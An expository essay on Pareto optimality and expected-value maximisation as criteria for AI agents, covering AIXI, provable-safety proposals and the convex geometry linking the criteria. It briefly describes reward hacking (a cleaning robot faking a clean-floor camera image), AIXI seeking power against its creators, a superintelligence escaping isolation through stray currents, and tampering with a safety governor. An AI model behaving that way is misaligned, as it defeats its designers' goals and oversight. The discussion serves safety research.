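# Pareto Optimality and Expected-Value Maximisation as Criteria for Judging an AI Agent's Goal Pursuit

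## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Pareto optimality and expected-value maximisation are two standards for judging how an agent chooses when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Both compare the agent's way of acting with the alternatives open to it. Pareto optimality, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, rules out a way of acting if some alternative would do at least as well in every situation the agent might be in and better in at least one. Expected-value maximisation requires the agent to do best on average, with likelier situations counting for more. Economists and decision theorists worked with both ideas long before anyone applied them to machines. They appeal to AI researchers because it may be possible to prove something about the rule by which a capable agent picks its actions, even though nobody can list in advance everything the agent will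 bring about.

The two standards have a definite meaning only once we define what an agent is, what a "situation" is and how to score the result. Much of the research defines these with the same model, general reinforcement learning.

### One cycle of interaction

In this model, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network, and observes through cameras and other sensors. The reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

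The "Two Coins Game" in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is a smaller example that is easier to calculate with. A player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

Legg and Hutter use a reward signal to give an agent its goal. They considered building the goal into the agent, but that would permanently tie each agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but that would require the agent to have a good command of language. Explanation doesn't work well even with dogs, which can be trained with treats instead. With a reward signal, the agent always pursues more reward, and whoever designs the environment decides what brings it.

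The rest of the model consists of definitions. Write $a_t$, $o_t$ and $r_t$ for the action, observation and reward in cycle $t$.

A **history** is the full record of what the agent has done and received so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \, a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$$

A **policy** is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The rule may be random, in which case it gives a probability for each action:

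$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

"Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one head until two heads have come up three times running, then guess two for ever". The second example shows that a policy already includes whatever learning the agent will do, so an agent that changes its behaviour in response to evidence is still following the same policy.

An **environment** is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action:

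$$\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

This definition is very permissive. Much work on reinforcement learning assumes that what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action, and often also that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. The environment may respond to something the agent did a thousand cycles ago, and it may contain traps, which are situations where reward stays low forever whatever the agent does.

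The model is restrictive in that it treats the agent and environment as separate, interacting only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for an agent in the real world, because the computer running the agent is part of the environment and the agent's actions can affect it.

### From rewards to value

Interaction may go on without end, and then the sum of all rewards can be infinite. An agent that earns a dollar every cycle and an agent that earns a dollar every second cycle would both end up with an infinite total, although the first is plainly doing better. The usual remedy is **discounting**, which makes later rewards count for less. In the commonest version one picks a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies $k$ cycles ahead by

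$$\gamma^k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The choice of $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent effectively plans. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten cycles away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and all rewards beyond the next 44 cycles together carry less than 1% of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold is 459 cycles. There is no mathematical basis for deciding which value is right.

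The **value** of a policy in one given environment is its expected total discounted reward there. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, applied to the start of the interaction:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is the average over all histories that policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ could produce together, weighted by probability. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum, so that the value lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

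The value of a policy depends on the environment. In the coin game with fair coins, exactly one head comes up half of the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so "always guess one" has a value of 0.5 and "always guess two" has a value of 0.25. If each coin is instead loaded to land heads nine times out of ten, exactly one head comes up 18% of the time and two heads 81% of the time, so the values become 0.18 and 0.81.

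The player does not know whether the coins are fair. The **environment class** is the set of environments that the agent, or the person judging it, treats as possible:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots\}$$

In this example the class has two members, "fair" and "loaded". The theory generally assumes that the true environment belongs to the class. That assumption is mild when the class is enormous but risky when it is as small as this one, because neither member describes coins that favour tails.

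A **prior** gives each environment in the class a weight before any observation. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, reads the weight as the degree of belief that this environment is the true one:

$$w_\nu > 0 \ \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu = 1$$

The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability of the agent's observations in that environment and then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose the player starts with a weight of one half on each environment and the first toss shows two heads. Fair coins do this with probability 0.25 and loaded coins with probability 0.81, so the weight on "loaded" rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.76. Leike points out that the player does not need a new plan after this update,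 as long as the discounting is consistent over time. A policy that was best under the original weights already covers what to do after two heads, and that part of it is also best under the new weights.

### Two environments and five policies

Leike states the general reinforcement learning problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of the class, and says this statement is deliberately vague. It leaves open how to weigh more reward in some environments against less in others. No single policy is best in every environment of any interesting class, so choosing one requires a rule for this trade-off.

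To illustrate the gap, suppose the class contains two environments, A and B, and the agent can choose from only five policies. The table gives each policy's value in each environment on a scale from 0 to 10 (multiplying every reward by ten does not change how the policies compare).

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 1 |
| P2 | 6 | 6 |
| P3 | 2 | 9 |
| P4 | 4 | 5 |
| P5 | 3 | 7 |

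P1 is the best policy in A but disastrous in B. P3 is the best in B but poor in A. P2 is decent in both, though it isn't the best in either.

A policy is **Pareto optimal** in an environment class if no other policy matches it in every environment of the class and beats it in at least one. In notation, there is no $\tilde\pi$ with

$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \ge V_\nu^{\pi} \ \text{ for all } \nu \in \mathcal{M} \quad \text{and} \quad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi} > V_\rho^{\pi} \ \text{ for some } \rho \in \mathcal{M}$$

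P4 fails this test because P2 does better in both environments, which means that P2 *dominates* P4. The other four policies pass. For each of them, every other policy does worse in A or in B.

A policy is **Bayes-optimal** for a given prior if no other policy has a higher value when one averages over the environment class with the prior as weights:

$$\pi \ \text{ maximises } \ \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

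This is the model's precise form of expected-value maximisation. With equal weights on A and B, P1 scores ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5, and P2 scores ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6. The same calculation gives 5.5 for P3, 4.5 for P4 and 5 for P5, so P2 is Bayes-optimal for this prior. Theorems connect the two criteria, but Pareto optimality depends only on the list of environments, whereas Bayes-optimality also depends on the weights.

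### AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the environment class close to its limit with an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, meaning roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate given unlimited time and memory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in each environment.

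The prior cannot give all these environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes, and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity instead of one. AIXI's prior gives more weight to simpler environments. Each environment's weight is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The justification is Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which uses the same kind of weighting. The objection has some force, because the requirement that the weights sum to one only rules out equal weights, and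 the preference for short programs is a further assumption. Genewein and colleagues themselves allow that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one.

No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a theoretical standard rather than a design. Computing the average requires determining what every program eventually outputs, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that has output nothing so far ever will. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can keep revising its answer forever. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing such a tie is harder than picking either action. A program can settle on actions whose value is within some small margin of the best, but nobody watching it could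 tell when it had settled.

### What "doing well" can mean

Suppose an agent puts equal weights on A and B and picks P2. This is a good choice given its beliefs, since no other policy in the table has a higher average. But if the true environment is A, the agent gets 6, three points less than P1 would have earned. Conversely, an agent with the same beliefs that picks P1 gets 9 in A, even though its choice was bad given those beliefs.

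Only somebody who already knew the environment could be sure of picking the best policy for it. Hutter calls that policy "optimal (but infeasible)" for this reason, and Leike rules it out as a standard for an agent that still has to learn which environment it is in. Bayes-optimality is feasible in a sense, because it is defined using only the weights that the agent starts with. A proof of Bayes-optimality therefore does not show how good those weights are.

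Both comparisons rely on the values in the table, which are sums of reward and may not reflect what people want. Suppose the robot's reward module checks a camera image to see whether the floor is clean. Holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera may then have the same value as cleaning the floor, or a higher value if it is quicker. An agent could therefore have true beliefs, choose perfectly given those beliefs, and still leave the floor dirty. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the more serious concern that the drive to maximise expected reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give it. The same paper extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, which score histories directly. This gives designers far more freedom to choose what the agent maximises,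 but they still have to find a function that ranks histories the way people would.

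## Why the proofs concern the agent's choices and not their outcomes

Someone worried about a powerful agent would most like a proof that it will never do serious harm. A proof of Pareto optimality or Bayes-optimality establishes something else, namely how the agent's policy compares with other policies, and the cleaning robot that holds a photograph in front of its camera could pass either test. The reason for aiming at such a proof anyway is a view about which proofs are possible at all. In outline:

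1. What an action leads to depends on the laws and the present state of the world, and nobody knows either completely.
2. Nobody can work out in advance the particular actions of an agent much more capable than they are.
3. The agent's program is a mathematical object, so one can reason exactly about how it gets from inputs to outputs.
4. A proof can therefore establish how the agent's choices relate to its beliefs and its goal, but not what those choices will bring about.

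The argument further claims that Pareto optimality and expected-value maximisation are the strongest relations of this kind anyone could hope to prove. Its four steps are fairly sound, with some qualifications, but this further claim is not.

### What nobody can foresee

The world is hard to predict even where physicists know its laws. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives the example of the three-body problem. There is no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and small errors in their estimated starting positions can grow until a long-range forecast is worthless. An agent in the physical world also deals with people, and models of psychology and society are far less successful than models of physics.

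Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is the usual example of an agent whose actions nobody can foresee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions and because moves they picked themselves would have been no better than their own chess, which was well short of Kasparov's. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore lose the ability to predict its moves unaided, even as they grow more confident that it will win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that Deep Blue's programmers relied on a "non-local criterion of optimality", meaning that the moves, whatever they were, would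 tend to steer the game towards a win.

Engineers usually make a system safe by imagining the events that could occur inside it, such as a valve failing in a nuclear reactor, and making each one harmless. A toaster may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it, because its designers imagined only bread. The designer of an agent that works in thousands of settings nobody has imagined can't go through the possible events in this way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this designer to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They think any assurance about such an agent has to come from verifying what it is trying to do.

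Chess supports only part of the argument. Deep Blue's programmers knew the rules completely, so its search through future positions was a search through what could really happen. Outside chess, an agent has only its own beliefs about the consequences of its actions. It may also be possible to prove limits on an agent's actions without being able to list them. For example, people could be confident that Deep Blue would not move a rook diagonally, even though they could not name its next move.

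The computation inside the agent is easier to reason about, because a working processor that starts in the same state with the same input always does the same thing. Proofs about it can also be long without becoming less reliable. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a comment on this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. The axioms behind a proof might be inconsistent, but if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If each step of an informal argument has a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten thousand steps are right is about 37%. This difference is important for an agent that may rewrite its own program many times.

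### Internal and physical Friendliness

Critics have often accused Yudkowsky of promising a provably "Friendly" AI, meaning roughly one that benefits people and does not destroy them. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky describes a narrower aim. The proof he had in mind would cover only events inside the processor and "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It would establish something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that the AI keeps this property whenever it modifies itself.

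That wording is close to the definition of Bayes-optimality, with the prior as the beliefs and the reward or utility as the goal function. Pareto optimality is a weaker criterion because it ignores the prior, and every policy is Pareto optimal when the environment class contains every computable environment.

Goertzel calls an AI with a proof of Yudkowsky's kind "internally" Friendly, and one whose effects on the world really are good "physically" Friendly. P2 in the table of five policies shows how much the two can differ. It is Bayes-optimal for equal weights on environments A and B, and the proof of this would still be correct if the true environment were a third one, C, that is missing from the agent's list and in which P2 earns nothing.

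Goertzel imagines aliens who annihilate any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ above 1000. If such aliens existed, an internally Friendly AI would get everyone killed through no fault of its own. Goertzel thinks that a proof of physical Friendliness would have to rule out such cases by assumption, so its conclusion would be only as reliable as those assumptions. He points out that somebody in the 1800s could have proved from the accepted laws of physics that nuclear weapons were impossible.

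He also describes a case where the AI and all the people it affects are programs running on one computer. What happens to those people is then part of the computation, so in principle someone could prove things about it in the same way as about the AI's reasoning. The proof would still not cover the computer itself, which somebody in the physical world could attack. This suggests that the important distinction is between what the formal model includes and what it leaves out, and that choices and outcomes differ in this respect only because we usually have a complete model of the program and an incomplete model of everything else.

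Goertzel's sketch of a design called GOLEM shows what an internal guarantee would have to assume. One component predicts what would happen if the system ran a given program. A second, the goal evaluator, scores each possible future, and a fixed "metaprogram" then installs the program with the best expected score. Goertzel conjectured, but did not prove, that such a system would keep its goal and basic structure through any amount of self-improvement, provided that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. A proof could not establish that these two conditions hold. Nor could it establish that the predictions are good, because the design tests its predictor only against records of the past.

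### The guarantees that early proposals asked for

The researchers who first called for provable AI safety mostly asked for something other than Pareto optimality or expected-value maximisation. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox want machines that have human-friendly values and provably retain them through repeated self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, open to outside inspection, that it and its planned upgrade are both safe. Yampolskiy and Fox do write of "maximizing for what humans value", but the guarantee they want is about which values the system has and whether those values last. They name neither criterion as the thing to prove, and they mention AIXI only as evidence that a system can be extremely intelligent whatever its reward function.

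*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's early research agenda, starts from expected utility and explains why it is not enough. Soares and Fallenstein write that defining good performance by choosing a utility function and calculating the expected utility of running the agent is "not a full specification", because it leaves open which possible realities to include, how to weight them, and how to score an agent within each. They raise the same objection to the rule "take the available action with the highest expected utility". A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so someone has to say what it means for other actions to be available and what would have happened if the program had taken them.

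In the general reinforcement learning model, the answers to these questions are an environment class, a prior, a sum of rewards, and a list of actions the agent can send across a fixed boundary. Soares and Fallenstein regard those answers as valuable but wrong for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They also note that the argument from unpredictability applies to machines as much as to people. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, since an agent able to do that would already be as smart. Like people, the agent would have to trust a general argument about how the successor chooses.

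The closest thing to an endorsement is in MIRI's 2014 overview of safety research. It calls for researchers to formalise "optimality criteria for arbitrary reasoners", such as ideal inference, ideal calculation of expected value and ideal coordination between agents. MIRI thought that such models were probably not needed to build a general AI but were plausibly needed to build a safe one, because they would help engineers construct parts that people can inspect. So the programme included expected value as one of several foundations for later proofs, which is a weaker claim than calling it the strongest guarantee available.

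### Lessons from "provable security"

Cryptographers have been proving things about their systems for decades, and their experience shows what can go wrong. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by being able to factor a certain large number. Factoring large numbers seems very hard, so people called the system "provably secure". But as Muehlhauser points out, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rabin's theorem therefore doesn't prove that decrypting the messages is hard either.

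The system also had a weakness that the theorem did not cover. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the whole system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text the attacker had chosen. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off while it decrypts. All of these attacks used a channel that the mathematical model of the system did not include, and none of them revealed a mistake in a proof.

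The standard model's separation of agent and environment leaves a similar gap, since a real computer also draws power, gives off heat and emits radiation. Yampolskiy and Fox mention that a superintelligence might find a use for the tiny electrical currents that connect a supposedly isolated AI to the outside world. A theorem that quantifies over policies does not cover these physical effects.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Muehlhauser gives the example of OMS, a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof was only four pages long, but it contained an error that had gone undetected.

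Muehlhauser seems right to conclude that proofs give more confidence than one could have without them, but never certainty. The second half of his slogan for Friendly AI is "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work". His examples show that proven systems can fail, which is not evidence that unproven ones always do.

### Verification and validation

Jilk thinks that even this modest confidence is hard to achieve, and he wants safety researchers to stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure". His argument relies on a distinction in software engineering between **verification**, which means checking whether a program conforms to its specification, and **validation**, which means checking whether a program that conforms to the specification would do what people need.

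For verification, Jilk uses nearly the same model of an agent as Hutter. He divides all possible histories into good and bad ones and calls the set of good ones $G$. A policy $P$ passes if it never leads out of $G$, whatever the agent observes:

$$h\,P(h)\,x \in G \quad \text{for every } h \in G \text{ and every observation } x$$

He then asks whether a general procedure could take any agent's program and determine whether it passes. None can, by Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, suppose a robot must never move faster than walking pace. Its program runs an unrelated calculation in the background, one step per cycle, keeps the robot slow until the calculation finishes, and then switches to full speed. The robot obeys the rule only if the calculation runs forever, and no general method can determine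 whether a calculation runs forever.

Jilk's published proof contains a small error. The theorem needs a set $G$ that an agent can stay inside, but his condition requires only that, for each possible observation, some action would have been good. The rule "always guess the coin correctly" meets this condition, because there is a correct guess for each way the coin might land. But no policy can be sure of following that rule, and a checker that always answers "no" is right every time. The theorem holds if the condition instead requires a single action that stays good whatever the agent observes next.

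The theorem rules out a universal checker, but Jilk is clear that it doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never does anything is harmless. The same holds for the optimality criteria. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program's policy is Bayes-optimal (as long as some programs' policies are and some are not), but designers may still be able to prove it for a program they wrote with the proof in mind. Jilk stresses the labour involved, since every revision of the program needs a new proof, and the proof for an agent that learns has to cover every possible history of observations.

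He suggests a less demanding arrangement, a "deontological governor", which is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it only if the resulting history stays in $G$. Engineers would have to verify the governor only once, however much the agent behind it changed. But the rules must also forbid tampering with the governor and cover cases where the agent builds a successor. A rule that allows only well-behaved successors is subject to the same theorem, since applying it means checking arbitrary programs.

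Jilk worries more about validation. To choose $G$ so that good histories have good consequences, designers must work backwards from consequences to actions, which requires a complete model of the world. He considers the rule "never kill a human". If the designers list the ways of killing, the list will have gaps, and an agent that gains from a killing will find one. If they instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", the difficulty becomes defining "cause".

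His sharpest objection is to proofs about an agent's intentions. Suppose a robot contains a component that only outputs "good" or "bad", depending on which kind of action it intends. The developers build it to always output "good" and can easily prove that it does. The robot then has provably good intentions, but the developers know nothing about how it will behave, because that depends on everything between this component and the motors.

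How badly this damages the optimality criteria depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the actions in the theorem are the signals sent to the motors and the observations are the raw signals from the cameras, then a proof of Bayes-optimality covers everything the computer does, and Jilk's trick doesn't work. If the theorem covers only a planning module that ranks options such as "fetch the medicine", while unverified software interprets the images and moves the arm, the objection applies in full. Muehlhauser suggests that early general AIs might be built this way, with only the top layer of control designed for formal proof.

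### Bounding the probability of harm

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reject the conclusion that we must settle for proofs about an agent's choices. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that powerful hardware should take no action without a proof that the action meets a formal specification. In their main example, terrorists want to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a design without a proof that it is safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof of its own, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

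The proposal gets around the unpredictability of clever agents by requiring the AI to supply a proof with each suggestion and having a simple machine check that proof. Nobody then has to foresee what the AI will suggest, or trust the AI. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is extremely difficult, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines of code. The proposal resembles Jilk's governor, except that the agent does the hard work of showing that an action is allowed.

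Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about probability, which would show that undesirable outcomes are less likely than some stated limit. In the notation used so far, with $P_\nu^\pi(\text{harm})$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the specified harm in environment $\nu$, such a proof would establish that

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, P_\nu^\pi(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon$$

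Bayes-optimality uses the same kind of average, so the bound adds only a definition of the harm. Anyone who trusts the class and the prior enough to be reassured by a proof of Bayes-optimality has no reason to reject such a bound as too dependent on a world model. The bound also addresses people's worries more directly. It isn't stronger in every respect, since a synthesis machine that never makes anything satisfies it perfectly, even though a machine that safely made useful DNA would dominate the idle one. But it is enough to refute the claim that the optimality criteria are the strongest thing one could prove.

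Under special conditions, Bayes-optimality implies a bound on harm. Suppose the goal gives a score of 0 to any history that contains the harm and at most 1 to any other. A policy's average score then cannot exceed one minus its probability of harm. If we can show that some policy has an average score of at least 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy must score at least as much, so its probability of harm under the prior is at most 1%. This is the strongest form of the argument from unpredictability, because we don't have to know what the optimal policy does, but it works only if the goal already counts the harm as the worst possible result. Pareto optimality implies no similar bound, because a policy that does better than every other in one very unlikely environment is Pareto optimal however much harm it does in the rest.

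Checking actions one at a time allows small risks to accumulate. If each approved action carries an independent risk of one in a million, a million approved actions carry a total risk of about 63%. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the whole policy or shrink as the agent keeps acting.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path to guaranteed safety. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may well find it. This reasoning is sound for a fully described computer but not for the physical world, where a missing proof shows only that the harm occurs in some world that fits the axioms. That world may not be the actual one, since the axioms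 may omit whatever fact prevents the harm.

The reverse problem, where the axioms leave out a fact that makes the harm possible, is more dangerous. Rabin's model left out the tricked user in this way. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a computer chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door that does not appear in the chip's logical design. They accept that a formal description of hardware is an approximation, and they list measuring and bounding its errors as an unsolved problem.

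Those errors add directly to the guarantee. If the model's probability for any event can differ from the true one by up to $\delta$, a proof that harm has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in the model gives

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion and a $\delta$ of 1%, the true probability could still be slightly over 1%. Better theorem provers can make $\varepsilon$ as small as anyone likes, but only measurements of the world can reduce $\delta$.

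## How Pareto optimality and expected value fit together

A policy that maximises a weighted average of values is automatically Pareto optimal, provided that every environment in the class has a positive weight. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose policy $\pi$ has the highest average for some positive weights $w_\nu$, and suppose another policy $\tilde\pi$ dominated it. Multiply each policy's value in every environment by that environment's weight and add up the results:

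$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \; > \; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

The inequality is strict because the environment where $\tilde\pi$ does better has a positive weight. This contradicts $\pi$ having the highest average, so no such $\tilde\pi$ exists. Hutter proved the theorem this way for general environments, and the proof also covers countably infinite classes. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy in the very large class of environments AIXI considers.

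Hutter drew a slightly stronger conclusion, which he called balanced Pareto optimality, from the same sum. If designers replace a Bayes-optimal policy with another one, the weighted gains can't exceed the weighted losses. For example, with equal weights on environments A and B, replacing P2 with P1 gains three points in A and loses five in B. If only one environment gets worse, the gain in any other is at most the loss multiplied by the ratio of the worse environment's weight to the other's.

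That ratio can be very large. Because its prior favours simplicity, AIXI may refuse to give up a thousandth of the possible reward in one environment, even to turn total failure into total success in another that is ten bits more complex.

The proof fails if some weights are zero. Suppose we add to the table a policy P6 that earns 9 in A and 0 in B. An agent that puts all its weight on A is indifferent between P6 and P1, which also earns 9 in A, even though P1 dominates P6. The definition of a prior used so far avoids this by requiring every weight to be positive.

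### Coin flips and the fifth policy

Now take the reverse question, whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted average. In the table of five policies, the answer is no. Write $w$ for the weight on A, so that B has weight $1-w$. Each policy's average is then a simple function of $w$:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Average | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 1 | $1 + 8w$ | $w$ is at least 5/8 |
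| P2 | 6 | 6 | $6$ | $w$ is between 3/7 and 5/8 |
| P3 | 2 | 9 | $9 - 7w$ | $w$ is at most 3/7 |
| P4 | 4 | 5 | $5 - w$ | never |
| P5 | 3 | 7 | $7 - 4w$ | never |

P4 is never best because P2 dominates it. P5 is never best either, even though none of the other four policies dominates it. P3 does worse than P5 in A, and the other three do worse in B. P5 comes closest to being best at $w = 3/7$, where it is still about 0.7 points behind P2 and P3.

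The puzzle disappears if the agent is allowed to flip a coin. Suppose that before its first action it flips a fair coin to decide between P2 and P3, and then follows the chosen policy for good. Its value in each environment is halfway between theirs:

$$\tfrac12 (6, 6) + \tfrac12 (2, 9) = (4,\ 7.5)$$

This beats P5's (3, 7) in both environments. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since any mix that gives P2 a probability between 1/4 and 2/3 dominates P5. So P5 passed the Pareto test earlier only because the list of alternatives left out mixtures.

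*Complete Class*, an online essay about the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, has a starker example with three options and two possible worlds. The first option is worth 2 in each world, and the other two are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of these dominates the first, but a fair coin flip between them does, because its expected value is 5.5 in both worlds.

A Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomise between policies, because a mixture's average score lies between the averages of the policies in it and so cannot exceed the best of them. Allowing mixtures as alternatives does make the Pareto test harder to pass, and in a finite class, every policy that passes this stricter test is best for some weights.

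### The separating line

To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value in A on the horizontal axis and its value in B on the vertical axis. If the agent can mix policies, it can also reach every point on the straight line between any two of these points, so the set of reachable points, $S$, is convex, with no dents or holes. In the example, the upper-right edge of $S$ runs from P1 to P2 to P3, and P5 lies below the stretch between P2 and P3.

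Take any Pareto-optimal point $v$ in $S$, and let $Q$ be the set of all points that would dominate it, whether or not a policy can reach them. $Q$ is the region above and to the right of $v$. It is also convex, and it has no point in common with $S$, because otherwise some policy would dominate $v$. By a standard theorem of geometry, one can draw a straight line between two convex sets that don't overlap. With $n$ environments instead of two, the line becomes a flat surface with $n-1$ dimensions, called a hyperplane. In either case, there are numbers $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, not all zero, such that

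$$\sum_i w_i s_i \; \le \; \sum_i w_i q_i \qquad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } q \in Q$$

None of these numbers can be negative. If $w_1$ were negative, we could make the right-hand side arbitrarily low by choosing points of $Q$ with ever higher values in environment 1, and the inequality would fail. We can therefore rescale the numbers to add up to one and treat them as weights. $Q$ also contains points arbitrarily close to $v$, so $v$ maximises the weighted average over $S$.

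The slope of the separating line gives the relative weights. At P2 the line can tilt a little without cutting into $S$, so P2 is best for a range of weights. A mixture of P1 and P2 lies on a straight edge of $S$, where only one separating line fits, so the mixture is best only when $w = 5/8$.

The argument requires a single number for each policy in each environment, which excludes agents with incomplete preferences. Also, an agent's choice of P2 shows only that it acts *as if* its weight on A were between 3/7 and 5/8. The agent may have no such weight internally, and any weight it does have may be absurd. For example, P1 is Pareto optimal even though it is a disaster in B, and an agent convinced that it is in A will choose it.

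So Pareto optimality doesn't set the weights that expected-value maximisation needs. Proving that an agent's policy is Pareto optimal rules out P4 and P5, but choosing between P1, P2 and P3 also requires deciding how likely A is.

### When a weight has to be zero

The separating line guarantees only weights of at least zero, but the proof of Pareto optimality needs weights above zero. The two results are therefore not quite converses, and *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the gap between them exactly.

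The gap appears when the edge of $S$ is curved. Suppose an agent can reach any pair of values $(a, b)$ with $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, since no other reachable point has a value of 1 in A. But an agent that gives B even 1% of the weight will prefer a point slightly further round the curve, which loses about 0.00005 in A and gains about 0.01 in B. Only an agent that gives B zero weight will choose (1, 0).

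Che and colleagues show that the gap closes when $S$ has only flat sides. This is always the case when there are finitely many environments, actions and observations and the interaction ends after a fixed number of cycles, because there are then finitely many deterministic policies, and $S$ consists of them and their mixtures. In such a problem, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for some prior with positive weights. An agent that acts forever has infinitely many deterministic policies, so $S$ can have curved sides.

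Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that are best for positive weights. With three or more environments, though, some limits of such points are dominated. Che and colleagues found an exact condition that works in rounds. The first round keeps only the points that are best for a chosen set of weights, which may include zeros. Each later round keeps the best of the survivors under new weights, and the weights in the last round must all be positive. A point is Pareto optimal exactly when some choice of weights lets it survive every round.

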